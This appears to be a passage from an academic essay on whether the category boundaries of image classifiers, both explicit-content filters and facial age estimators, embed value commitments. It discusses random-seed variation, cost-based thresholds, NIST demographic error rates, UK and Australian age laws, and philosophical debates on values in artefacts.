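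Annotators cannot have judged a change too small to see. If such a change makes a classifier relabel a picture from "suggestive" to "explicit", the exact position of the boundary at that point does not reflect anyone's judgement about explicit pictures.

### Five differences from a human-made taxonomy

These findings suggest five ways in which a trained boundary differs from a taxonomy that people write and apply:

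- It has no stated rule.
- Nobody decided where the line runs.
- The features it depends on have no names.
- Its position varies by chance.
- No person applies it who could bend it or give a reason.

Bowker and Star's own cases undercut some of these differences, especially the lack of a stated rule. Apartheid officials also sorted people by sight without a usable rule. They had a written law, and Hive's categories have written descriptions, but nobody could have worked out from either text how a borderline case would be classified. If Bowker and Star's account covers race classification, the lack of a rule does not put image classifiers outside it.

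Bowker and Star's cases also include lines that nobody chose on principle. The size of the census sheets, for example, limited the first list of diseases. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, divide developers' choices into intentional, conventional and arbitrary ones, though they think most choices are a mixture. A developer who adds a technique to make a model fairer chooses intentionally. One who uses a popular architecture without checking that it suits the task follows convention, and picking a random seed is arbitrary. The limit set by the census sheets was more like a convention than an arbitrary choice. But the committee could read the finished list and object to an entry, whereas a developer can approve a model after checking its accuracy and a sample of its answers but cannot inspect the whole boundary.

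The lack of names for an image classifier's features only partly distinguishes it from human officials. Officials could say they had looked at someone's hair or profile, even if they could not say how much each had counted. Because reputation was a named criterion, David Wong's neighbours could swear that people accepted him as White. If a filter hides someone's photograph, that person does not know which feature to dispute. Researchers can test for a cue by removing it, as Burgert and colleagues did, but they have to suspect it first. Human judgement has a similar limit, since people can recognise a face without being able to explain how.

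Chance affects human sorting as well. Another official might have judged the same profile differently, especially if a case took only twelve minutes. But one official's quirks affect only the people who come before that official, while every copy of a model has the quirks of its training run and applies them to similar pictures until someone retrains it. Chance is also easier to study in a network, because a developer can repeat a training run with a different seed, whereas nobody could repeat a hearing from the 1960s with only the official changed.

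The most important difference for Bowker and Star's account is that no person applies the rule. They show that people adapt written schemes as they use them, as English juries did when they refused to impose the death penalty. A purpose-built classifier has no such discretion. An operator can have a person review doubtful pictures, but a platform that acts within seconds usually does so before anyone looks. General vision-language models can state a reason, though it may not be what produced the answer. Human discretion was not always a benefit, since it also let apartheid officials use whichever test gave the result they wanted.

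### Is machine sorting a new kind of order?

Some sociologists think machine learning sorts people in a new way. In *The Crisis of Social Categories in the Age of AI*, John-Mathews and Cardon (2023) compare two datasets on loan applicants. An older German one describes 1,000 applicants by 20 variables, such as their type of job and the purpose of the loan. A newer one records online purchases, phone use, movements and social media posts. With the German data, a designer can still ask whether the variables stand for qualities that ought to matter, such as being able to repay. With the newer data, the model combines small traces of behaviour into patterns that are very hard to interpret. This makes it harder for a critic to show that the result is unfair, because there is no obvious group to compare the applicant with.

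Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, see more continuity. They argue that bureaucracies and learning algorithms both have the power to classify, but that people find it harder to answer back to an algorithm. When American lenders refused loans to whole neighbourhoods of mostly Black residents, anybody could see the pattern on a map. A credit score is individual and abstract, and a lender may now base it partly on how well someone keeps their phone charged. People can hardly organise against a system if they do not know which group it has put them in or who else is in that group.

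Both arguments fit systems that track behaviour better than they fit image filters. A filter returns a category such as "explicit", an ordinary word from a list that people wrote. Someone who learns that a filter labelled their holiday photograph explicit and hid it knows what the label means and can object to it. The steps the filter takes from the picture to the label, however, have no clear meaning.

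Bechmann and Bowker reply that human classification continues at every step of machine learning, from defining the task to reading the errors. Fourcade and Healy (2017) had made a similar point about scores in *Categories All the Way Down*. A credit score depends on what somebody decided to count as a credit event. If a bank lowers its customers' credit limits, their scores get worse even though they have done nothing. Fourcade and Healy also accept that machine learning makes the reasons behind a result harder to recover.

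This reply works for the list of categories, the labels and the collection of pictures, but not for the seed, which is a random number and doesn't classify anything. If two training runs use the same labels but different seeds, and a picture is "explicit" after one and "suggestive" after the other, no human category explains the difference. Human categories may still explain why the picture was close enough to the boundary for the seed to change the result.

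Developers who know of the variation can also address it by combining the answers of several networks, or by sending pictures on which the networks disagree to a person. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, reduced disagreement between equally good models partly by correcting labels that none of the models could reproduce. This method needs care for a category like "explicit", because a label that no good model can reproduce may be a mistake, but it may also record an unusual judgement that was right.

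### Separating the labels from chance

A developer can find out which parts of a boundary, such as that of a filter for explicit pictures, come from the labels by varying the labels and the random seed separately.

1. Two panels of people, A and B, label the same training pictures. The panels differ in their members or in their instructions.
2. The developer trains 50 networks on A's labels and 50 on B's, using the same 50 seeds for both.
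3. All 100 networks classify the same new pictures, and the developer counts how many flag each one.

These invented figures show three possible results.

| New picture | Flagged after training on A's labels | Flagged after training on B's labels | What changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman breastfeeding | 47 of 50 | 6 of 50 | The labels |
| Blurred beach scene | 26 of 50 | 23 of 50 | The seed |
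| Man holding a bra | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 | Neither |

With 50 runs on each side, a gap of less than about 20 percentage points on a single picture could easily be chance. The "neither" result does not show that the filter is free of value judgements, because all 100 networks share an architecture, training pictures and probably some earlier training on other data. The developer would have to vary those too. One of the filters that Leu and colleagues tested had no training labels for explicit pictures, and it still wrongly flagged women more often than men.

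The developer should then total the results for each group of people pictured. For an age check, this means comparing error rates, because dates of birth give the right answers. People disagree about which pictures are explicit, so for that filter it is safer to compare how often it flags each group. Suppose that, whatever the seed, networks trained on A's labels flag 18% of harmless beach photographs of women and 6% of those of men, but flag a different set of women each time. Chance then affects which women the filter flags, but doesn't explain why it flags women more often. If networks trained on B's labels flag only 7% of the photographs of women, the gap came largely from A's labels.

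A difference between the panels may also come from carelessness. To check, the developer can split panel A into two random halves and train networks on the labels from each. If the halves differ as much as A and B do, the difference between the panels is probably noise.

Existing studies cover parts of this test. Apicella and colleagues varied the seed but kept the labels fixed. Rastogi and colleagues showed that different panels would label some pictures differently, but they did not train classifiers on those labels.

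A hundred training runs are practical for a small network, and Lockfisch and colleagues trained 1,500 models for their study. Training a large general model from scratch a hundred times is not practical. If the model follows a written policy, an operator could instead compare the effects of edits that change the policy's meaning with the effects of edits that only reword it. Answers that change when the policy is only reworded do not depend on its content.

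## Setting the threshold and acting on the result

A person decides that a score of 0.90 is enough to hide a picture, although the random seed may determine whether the picture scores 0.88 or 0.91. Because this threshold is a single, chosen number, it is the easiest part of the boundary to question. Under certain conditions, people can also infer from it how bad the operator considers each kind of mistake.

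### The cost rule

An age check can admit a child, which is a false positive if "old enough" is the positive answer, or stop an adult, which is a false negative. Let *p* be the probability that a person is an adult, and let $C_{FP}$ and $C_{FN}$ be the costs of the two mistakes. Admitting the person has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and stopping them has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Admitting is the cheaper choice when

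$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

If admitting a child is nine times as bad as stopping an adult, the check should admit people only when *p* is above 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so nobody has to measure how bad either mistake is on its own. The computer scientist Charles Elkan set out a general form of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001).

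The rule also implies that a threshold *t* is right for someone who thinks a false positive is *t*/(1 − *t*) times as bad as a false negative. Bluesky's threshold of 0.90 for sexual activity therefore fits the view that wrongly labelling a post "porn" is nine times as bad as missing one. Its threshold of 0.96 for self-harm gives a ratio of 24. Few people would defend that ratio, since a missed self-harm picture may hurt a vulnerable reader and a wrong label is mostly a nuisance. It seems more likely that nobody at Bluesky did this calculation, or that Hive's scores are not probabilities.

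The calculation requires well-calibrated scores, and softmax does not guarantee them. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that the networks of the time were often overconfident. For a category like "explicit", the correct label can only be what some panel of people would say. If the panel would call only 70% of the pictures that score 0.90 explicit, an operator who acts at 0.90 is accepting a ratio of 7 explicit pictures to 3 others instead of 9 to 1.

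The rule also gives every mistake the same weight, regardless of whom it harms. Hiding a picture that shows how to check for breast cancer is probably worse than hiding a holiday photograph, but the same threshold applies to both.

### Inductive risk

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid choices of this kind. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. The claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison should require stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

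Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject a hypothesis. They can report how probable it is and let the people who act on it weigh the consequences. Those people have different purposes, so no single verdict would suit them all. For example, a batch of vaccine may be safe enough for animals but not for children.

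Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that anyone who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is the right one. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), developed the point by looking at earlier stages of research. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats that had eaten dioxin and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Each of them had to decide how to classify borderline slides, and calling too many or too few of them tumours has consequences for public health. Annotators face the same kind of decision when they label borderline pictures, so such judgements may affect a classifier's scores before any operator sets a threshold.

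Jeffrey's division of labour is close to how companies sell image classifiers. Hive returns scores and lets its customers decide how to act on them. Hanaoka and colleagues at NIST measure error rates but don't recommend a cut-off. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, suggests that websites add a margin above the legal age but lets them choose how large it is. Biometric Update reports that Yoti, a British company that sells age estimation, objected to this.

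Each of these organisations has a reason to leave the choice to the next one, but somebody at the platform has to set a threshold because the software cannot act without one. Jeffrey imagined a decision-maker who receives a probability and considers what is at stake. The platform instead fixes its rule before seeing any cases, and the software applies it to all of them. Jeffrey's reply can therefore move the value judgement out of the laboratory but not out of a deployed classifier.

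### Age limits in Britain and Australia

Since July 2025, Britain has required sites that carry pornography to keep out under-18s with "highly effective" age checks. Since December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. The British government announced its own under-16 ban in June 2026 (Ofcom, *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026*) and plans to introduce it in 2027. To keep out under-16s, a platform has to check that its other users are older, so many adults will have to verify their age too (Stanciuc, *UK social media ban*, 2026).

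In October 2026, Ofcom published its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026). According to VPNLab's *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026), the assessment accepts four methods: photo ID, digital identity services, bank data and facial age estimation. Ofcom's list for age 18 has seven. Facial estimates can be wrong by a few years around 16, so Ofcom suggests a "challenge age" above the limit, as in Challenge 25. People estimated to be below the challenge age would face a second check, which in practice would mean showing an identity document.

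The law firm Wiggin reports that Ofcom gives the same advice to services that already estimate ages from faces. Biometric Update reports that Ofcom also told dating services it expected them to introduce a challenge age. Presumably, some of them did not have one.

Australia's ban has reduced the number of children with accounts, but many still have them. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports a survey by the country's online safety regulator. In March and April 2026, 42.1% of 803 children aged 10 to 15 had an account on at least one restricted platform, down from 52.4% in late 2025. But 81.5% had used such a platform in the previous four weeks. These figures do not show how many children got past a face scan, because a platform may never have asked them for one.

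The government has since increased the pressure on platforms. It doubled the civil penalties in September (McConvey, 2026, *Australia expands eSafety powers, doubles penalties in platform accountability push*), and in October it was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube (Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations*). The country's High Court heard challenges to the ban itself in November (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*).

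### What a safety margin costs

Suppose the errors of an age estimator follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of three years. With a cut-off at 18, a person who is exactly 17 gets in if the estimate is at least one year too high, which happens 37% of the time. Raising the cut-off to 25 reduces this to 0.4%, but also stops most 22-year-olds.

To apply the cost rule, we have to convert an estimated age into a probability. Suppose also that applicants of every age near the limit are equally common. The probability that someone with an estimated age of *T* is at least 18 is then

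$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{T - 18}{3}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean. The last column of the table uses this to calculate how many times worse admitting a child has to be than stopping an adult for each cut-off to be the right one.

| Cut-off | 17-year-olds admitted | 22-year-olds stopped | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
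| 18 | 37% | 9% | 1 |
| 22 | 5% | 50% | about 10 |
| 25 | 0.4% | 84% | about 100 |
| 28 | 0.01% | 98% | about 2,300 |

A ratio of nine would put the cut-off at about 21.8, so Challenge 25 implies a much stronger preference for stopping children. That may be reasonable if an adult who is stopped needs only a minute to find a passport.

The ratio also depends on who the operator expects to apply. If children near the limit are only a tenth as common among applicants as adults near it, a person whose estimated age is 25 is even more likely to be an adult, and the implied ratio rises to about 1,000. Two operators who agree about the harm could still choose different cut-offs because they expect different applicants.

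An operator may also weigh the costs to itself rather than to society. Suppose a platform treats admitting a child as nine times as costly as stopping an adult, only because of the fines it risks. If the fines double, the ratio becomes 18, the threshold rises from 0.90 to about 0.95, and the cut-off in this example moves from 21.8 to 22.9. The new threshold would partly reflect the legislature's judgement, and the platform's view of children need not have changed.

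### What NIST measured

By August 2025, NIST had tested 33 algorithms on photographs from US government files. Hanaoka and colleagues report how often each one put the age of a 17-year-old at or above the cut-off, averaged over both sexes and six regions of birth. They also report how often each one stopped adults aged 18 to 71, giving every year of age the same weight. These are the results for three algorithms submitted in the summer of 2025, on well-lit photographs from immigration offices:

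| Algorithm | 17-year-olds admitted at 25 | Adults stopped at 25 | 17-year-olds admitted at 28 | Adults stopped at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 1.9% | 14.0% | 0.7% | 19.4% |
| Regula | 2.4% | 12.6% | 0.5% | 19.0% |
| Yoti | 6.7% | 9.2% | 1.9% | 15.2% |

Yoti's algorithm with a cut-off of 28 gave nearly the same results as Idemia's with a cut-off of 25. We therefore can't tell what an operator values from its cut-off unless we also know which algorithm it uses. A regulator that required every platform to use 25 would impose a different compromise on each supplier's customers.

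Assuming that errors follow a normal distribution was also too optimistic. Regula's errors for people aged 18 to 24 had a spread of about three years, as in the worked example. With that spread, a normal distribution implies that 0.6% of people aged seventeen and a half would be admitted at a cut-off of 25, but Regula's algorithm admitted 2.4% of 17-year-olds. Large overestimates were more common than a normal distribution implies, and they were concentrated in some groups.

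The next table shows the share of 17-year-olds in each of six groups that four algorithms estimated to be 25 or older. Neurotechnology submitted its two versions in October 2023 and July 2024.

| Group | Regula | Yoti | Neurotechnology, 2023 | Neurotechnology, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls born in East Africa | 7% | 11% | 39% | 8% |
| Girls born in East Asia | 1% | 12% | 24% | 26% |
| Girls born in Eastern Europe | 2% | 5% | 12% | 14% |
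| Boys born in East Africa | 0.3% | 1% | 76% | 12% |
| Boys born in East Asia | 0.2% | 2% | 36% | 37% |
| Boys born in Eastern Europe | 0% | 1% | 6% | 6% |

Some of these figures are uncertain by up to about five percentage points, but the main differences are much larger. Yoti's algorithm overestimated girls' ages more often than boys', while Neurotechnology's first version did the opposite with East Africans. Its second version greatly reduced the errors for East Africans and changed little for the other groups. Bowker and Star's account predicts that changing the classification scheme changes who bears the errors. Here a new model changed who bore them, even though the categories and the cut-off stayed the same.

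An algorithm that overestimates girls' ages will probably also stop fewer young women. Biometric Update reports results from May 2026 that fit this, in which a new algorithm called Onfido wrongly stopped 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men. The group with more children wrongly admitted may therefore also have fewer adults wrongly stopped, so which group an error favours depends on which mistake we mean.

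On one set of visa photographs, the lowest average error in age estimates fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years in 2024, and Biometric Update describes shrinking gaps between groups in the newest algorithms. But a low average error does not guarantee good results near a legal age limit. In February 2026, an algorithm from the company ROC had the lowest average error for people born in West Africa but ranked 25th on false positives for ages 17 to 22, according to Biometric Update.

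### Skin tone and ethnicity

Hanaoka and colleagues used region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and did not measure results by skin tone. They considered it technically unreliable to recover skin tone from a photograph, and they expected algorithms to respond to many other features too, such as cheekbones and jaws.

Australia's government, by contrast, commissioned a trial before its ban. The trial assessed more than 60 technologies from 48 suppliers, and the government said it had shown age checks to be practical and achievable. The final report found "no significant evidence" of systematic differences in error rates between skin tone groups. But Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reports that The Guardian analysed the trial's data and found age estimation was less accurate for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background.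 The age estimation volume of the Australian Government's *Age Assurance Technology Trial* itself says that Indigenous people were underrepresented.

Both findings could be true. People with similar skin tones can have quite different faces, so averaging their results by skin tone may hide a difference between ethnic groups. The categories the testers chose affected which inequalities they could find, much as Bowker and Star would expect.

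### Who has to prove their age

Bowker and Star's account also predicts that mistakes fall repeatedly on the same people, who experience what Bowker and Star call torque. A safety margin guarantees some of this. If an age check with a cut-off of 25 stopped everyone from 18 to 24 and nobody older, it would stop people at 7 of the 54 ages in NIST's measure, or 13%. A 20-year-old would have to produce another proof of age nearly every time, even though the inconvenience looks modest for adults in general.

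Hanaoka and colleagues considered whether to give this inconvenience less weight, because people just above the legal age might expect it. They rejected this, reasoning that the margin exists only because the technology is imperfect. To weight the error rates for children of different ages in a single score, they assumed that 60% of 17-year-olds but only about 1% of 13-year-olds would try to get past an age check. They call this model ad hoc and tell analysts to replace it. Both choices are judgements that affect an algorithm's score, and anyone can read them in the report, along with the reasons.

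Some adults remain under the cut-off for longer because of their faces. The algorithms' overestimates of the age of Noah Kalina, the artist with the daily self-portraits, often stayed at around five years for the whole period. Kalina is only one man, but his photographs show that an error can last for years. Someone whose age they underestimated by the same amount would have trouble with a cut-off of 25 until about the age of 30, however many pictures they took.

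Most people wrongly stopped by an age check can correct the error in minutes by showing a passport, because a date of birth settles the matter. Under apartheid, appeals against racial classification took over a year on average, and no document could have settled what race someone "really" was. The torque from an age check is therefore slight for an adult with papers.

Proving their age is harder for people without papers. VPNLab puts the number of 16- and 17-year-olds in Britain with neither a passport nor a driving licence at 150,000. They are old enough for social media under the planned ban, but many will look too close to 16 to pass a facial age check alone. Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks* says that those without valid photo ID will probably have to take action to get online. About 90% of this age group have a bank account, so a check based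 on bank data could help many of them if the platform offers one.

Appealing can also be risky. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said an attacker might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. One of its contractors had been using the photographs to review appeals about age. Users who had passed the first check had no reason to send one.

The closest parallel to the apartheid hearings is at the British border. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) describes the Home Office's May 2026 plan for using facial age estimation on people who arrive and say they are children. Many have no document that officials will accept, so there is no agreed record to correct the estimate against. In June, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and more than 60 other organisations wrote to the responsible minister to object (Collings, 2026, *EFF Joins 60+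 Groups Urging the UK to Halt Face Estimation*).

Classifying a child as an adult is the worse error both at the border and on a website, but its effects differ. A 17-year-old who gets into an adult website has what they wanted and will not complain. A 17-year-old asylum seeker whom officials treat as an adult may lose the care and schooling owed to a child and have to contest the decision without them. In NIST's tests, East African girls were among the groups whose ages several algorithms overestimated most often. Hanaoka and colleagues also found more of these errors on lower-quality photographs, such as those that border officers take with webcams.

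A wide margin would protect these children, but it would also place many adults in accommodation meant for children. People who fall within the margin on a website can show a passport, but at the border the only second check may be another person's judgement.

An appeal against a filter for explicit pictures also replaces one judgement with another, because no record can settle whether a picture is explicit. A mistake usually does much less harm, although it can be serious for someone who earns a living from their pictures.

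### When many services use the same classifier

A person whom one service wrongly rejects may be able to use another. Suppose three services each wrongly reject 10% of people. If their mistakes are independent, all three wrongly reject only 0.1% of people, but if they use the same classifier and threshold, they all reject the same 10%. Testing each service separately would not reveal this difference, because each has a 10% error rate in both cases.

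Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied results from 2020 to 2022 for commercial image, speech and text services. Cases that every available service got wrong were more common than they would be if the services made mistakes independently. When one service improved, it mostly helped people whom another service already classified correctly. Some shared failures are expected, since a badly blurred picture is hard for any classifier. Comparing models with people helps show whether hard cases explain all of these failures. On photographs of skin disease, the researchers found racial differences in the models' shared failures that did not appear among human doctors.

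The services in that study are old, but better models do not necessarily make more varied mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of language models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. These were multiple-choice text questions, so the 60% figure does not apply to images. The finding is still a reason to test for shared errors before relying on several general models to check one another.

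The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision does not necessarily wrong the person it affects, but that a moral problem arises when the same arbitrary rule shuts someone out of many opportunities at once. This is a reason to care about boundaries that depend on a random seed. A photographer can post a photograph elsewhere if one small website's filter hides it because of the seed, but if most large platforms license that filter, they could all hide it.

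For age checks, buying from different suppliers may not be enough. The six original algorithms that overestimated Kalina's age came from six different companies. If one estimator underestimates a person's age, the others may too. A second check protects such a person better if it relies on something other than a face. But photo ID is the main alternative under Ofcom's plan, so every platform could turn away a 16-year-old with a young face, no documents and no bank account, whichever supplier it uses.

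## When an embedded value counts as a commitment

A platform that sets its age cut-off at 25 has made a decision, and anyone can ask it why. Nobody decided how much a bra should raise a picture's "racy" score. The claim that both are normative commitments rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Every classification system embeds value choices.
2. The boundaries of a deployed image classifier form a classification system.
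3. A value choice embedded in a system is a normative commitment of whoever deploys the system.
4. Therefore, the boundaries of a deployed image classifier are normative commitments of whoever deploys it.

The first premise comes from Bowker and Star, whose detailed cases support it better for some systems than for "every" system. The second is easy to accept for a classifier as a whole, since people treat it as a classification system. But the conclusion is too strong. A system can embed value choices without embedding one in each of its boundaries, and the boundary between the California scrub-jay and Woodhouse's scrub-jay probably embeds none. At most, the argument could show that some of a classifier's boundaries are commitments.

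The third premise is the most doubtful because it goes from a claim about what a system contains to a claim about what someone is accountable for, and the word "value" may not mean the same thing in both.

### Four senses of "value-laden"

Ward (2021), in *On "Value-Laden" Science*, distinguishes four ways a value can bear on a choice. Ward writes about scientists, and about values other than knowledge itself, such as health or fairness. The same distinctions apply to people who build and run classifiers.

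| Relation between value and choice | Example |
|---|---|
| The value justifies the choice | Protecting children is a good reason to set an age cut-off above 18 |
| The value motivates the choice | Facebook left gender out of its picture descriptions to avoid wrong or offensive ones |
| Somebody's holding the value influences the choice | An annotator follows a client's instructions without knowing the client's reasons |
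| The choice helps or harms something of value | With no "child" category on its list, CLIP labelled more toddlers "thief" or "animal" |

A choice can be value-laden in one of these senses and not in another. Ward's *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?* gives the example of Peter, who stops eating meat only to fit in with his vegetarian friends. Animal suffering also justifies his decision, but it did not motivate him. In another example, Keira wants to save money, so she picks the ten cheapest dogs at a shelter and lets her son Randall choose one from their photographs. He takes the cutest. Her frugality shaped his choice, although saving money was not among his reasons. The annotators in Sofia who sorted faces into a client's seven ethnic groups were in much the same position as Randall, because they too chose from options that someone else had set.

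Bowker and Star's evidence is strongest for effects. They write that "classifications and standards give advantage or they give suffering", and they apply this even to the American market's preference for VHS videotapes over Betamax, which no single person decided. Their archives also show influence and motives in some cases, such as that of the nurses who wanted hospitals to see their work, but for the census sheets that limited the first list of diseases, there is only an effect.

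A commitment needs a position on how to treat cases and someone others can ask to justify it. Having an effect is not enough. Ward imagines city commissioners who build pickleball courts in a park, and quarrels about the courts then divide the town. The decision harms the community, but it would be strange to say that the commissioners were committed to discord.

An embedded value can count as a commitment without a good justification. Apartheid's race laws were commitments of the South African state, although nothing justified them. The motive doesn't matter much either. A platform that copies a supplier's suggested threshold out of laziness still has a rule about which pictures to hide.

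The argument works only if the first and third premises are both true under the same meaning of "value choice". If it means any choice with good or bad effects, the first premise is plausible but the third is false, as the pickleball courts show. If it means a position that somebody took, the third premise is much more plausible, but Bowker and Star have not shown that somebody took a position at every boundary of every classification system.

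### Do objects contain values?

Philosophers of technology have a related dispute about whether an object can contain a value. The best-known example is the roughly two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that the planner Robert Moses had them built too low for buses. This would have kept poor and Black New Yorkers, who depended on public transport, away from the beaches.

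Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the story to a 1974 biography of Moses and found that it rested on two interviews, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a planner who remembered stopping his car, buying a yardstick and measuring a bridge at eleven feet. But American parkways excluded buses and lorries anyway, with one exception near Washington, and raising the bridges would have cost a lot. People could also reach the beaches by other routes. Joerges suggests that Moses cared about scenery, since he had each bridge fitted to its surroundings.

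Joerges does not clear Moses of prejudice, and Moses had also blocked a railway branch to Jones Beach. In a reply to critics, *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999), Joerges denied that he had set out to disprove Winner's account. But the height of a bridge is equally consistent with prejudice, thrift and a love of landscape, and only letters, minutes or witnesses could show which one motivated Moses. If a rule already kept buses off the road, the bridges did little more to exclude them.

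The philosopher Joseph Pitt denies that artefacts contain values in any interesting sense. He argued in 2014 that if they did, we should be able to find the values by examining the artefact. A drawing of a bridge gives numbers for its height and the depth of its roadbed, but nothing in the drawing marks either number as a human value.

Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, replies that a value can be present even if people fail to notice it, and that they can often identify it with some thought. Under Miller's test, an artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. Miller's examples include bars that divide a city bench into seats so that homeless people cannot lie down on it. The Long Island bridges would fail the test if Joerges is right about the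 cost and the ban on buses, although Miller accepts Winner's story for the sake of argument.

Miller's test is about physical objects, but it can be extended to classifiers. Hive's rule about women's and men's chests would probably pass, since it is hard to justify treating them differently without some norm about women's bodies. A single weight inside the network would not pass, because its value has another explanation, namely that it reduced the average error in training.

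Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, finds Miller's reply unconvincing but still rejects neutrality. Heyndels argues that Pitt mistakenly describes artefacts as merely physical objects, when people make them to do something. Researchers can identify the values involved by finding out what an artefact is for and what it does, including any harmful functions that nobody intended. Heyndels also notes that Pitt defends the claim that artefacts *cannot* embody values, so one possible counterexample refutes it. Refuting it therefore doesn't show how many artefacts embody values.

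The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes set a stricter condition. They distinguish the value that designers intend, the value that an artefact embodies and the value that people realise by using it. On their account, an artefact embodies a value only if its designers made it for the sake of that value and it serves the value because they did. A sea dike embodies safety, and a well-made age check would embody the protection of children. If the check admits underage girls born in East Africa more often than other children, its use realises that protection unequally, but the check does not embody the inequality, because nobody designed it for that purpose. Heyndels would therefore count the errors that worry critics most as embedded values, but van de Poel and Kroes would not.

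The question about commitments does not depend on who is right. A commitment belongs to a person or an institution, and Pitt accepts that people's decisions involve values, so there could be commitments about a classifier even if it contained no values.

An artefact can also embed a value that nobody is committed to any longer. Miller stresses that technology outlasts its makers. In 2016 the US nuclear arsenal still depended on computers from the 1970s that used eight-inch floppy disks, and organisations often no longer fully understand how their old systems work. Something similar happened much faster with NudeNet, whose developers used a Yahoo classifier to label their first training pictures. A person who installs NudeNet today inherits Yahoo's judgements, perhaps without having heard of them. The third premise doesn't allow for such cases, because it assigns every embedded value to whoever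 deploys the system.

### If everything is political

Pitt also objects that the claim is trivial, because all decisions weigh one risk against another and so involve values. Calling a technology value-laden then means only that people made decisions about it. Ward, who does not share Pitt's conclusion about artefacts, also considers the broad claim that science involves values fairly trivial, since people pursue science partly to improve health or earn money. Bowker and Star's claim that each category favours some point of view is open to the same objection. If it is equally true of "explicit" and "western scrub-jay", it gives no reason to examine one before the other.

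Miller answers that values in technology are special because they are hard to remove. The builders of the New York subway could easily have planned for disabled access, but adding it now would mean digging up much of the system. The answer fits ImageNet, whose 2011 categories are still in use, but not a threshold, which an operator can change in a minute.

Things can share a property and still differ in how much it matters. Every building can burn, but fire inspectors still have to decide which to visit first. For a category boundary, it helps to ask what the alternatives were, who gains or loses by it, and who can be held responsible for it.

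| Boundary | Alternatives | Who gains or loses | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two species of scrub-jay | Count them as one | Few people, unless a law protects one species | The ornithologists who revise the checklist |
| Women's nipples explicit, men's not | One rule for all chests | Women, whose pictures platforms hide more often | Hive, and platforms that adopt its rule |
| Age cut-off of 25 | Another age, or another kind of check | Children, whom it protects, and young adults, who need papers | The seller or platform |
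| The exact point where "suggestive" becomes "explicit" in one trained model | Another seed | Whoever posts a picture close to that point | Perhaps nobody |

This answer limits what critics can draw from the general claim that all classification is political. The claim gives them little more than a reason to look, and the case for examining a particular boundary has to rest on evidence about that boundary.

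### Boundaries that nobody chose

Suppose a filter hides someone's holiday photograph, but would have allowed it if training had started from a different random seed. One could reasonably say that this decision reflects no commitment, because nobody took a position on the photograph and the developer had no way to inspect the category boundary before deploying the model.

Philosophers of science have discussed a similar case. Some of them argue that when evidence does not settle a scientific choice, values must. Others reply that the scientist could flip a coin. Ward tests this "randomizer reply" against each sense of "value-laden", with different results:

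- **Effects.** The coin makes no difference, because the result helps or harms people however the scientist reached it.
- **Motives.** The reply works, since values need not have motivated the scientist to prefer one option.
- **Influence.** The result depends on whether somebody's values led to the use of the coin.
- **Justification.** The scientist avoids appealing to values, but only by giving up on justifying the choice at all.

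The philosopher P. D. Magnus objects that flipping a coin is itself a choice made for reasons. Someone who flips a coin between two restaurants wants lunch and doesn't want to spend long deciding. Ward accepts that there may be such reasons, but points out that the results of a justified procedure are not automatically justified in the same way.

A developer who trains a network only once usually selects it arbitrarily rather than randomly. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, call a selection random if people leave it to chance on purpose, as when a city uses a lottery to give scarce public housing to some of many equally needy applicants. They call it arbitrary if people make it without thought, perhaps without knowing that there was a choice. A developer who runs the training program, checks the accuracy and deploys the result has probably not decided to leave the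 selection to chance.

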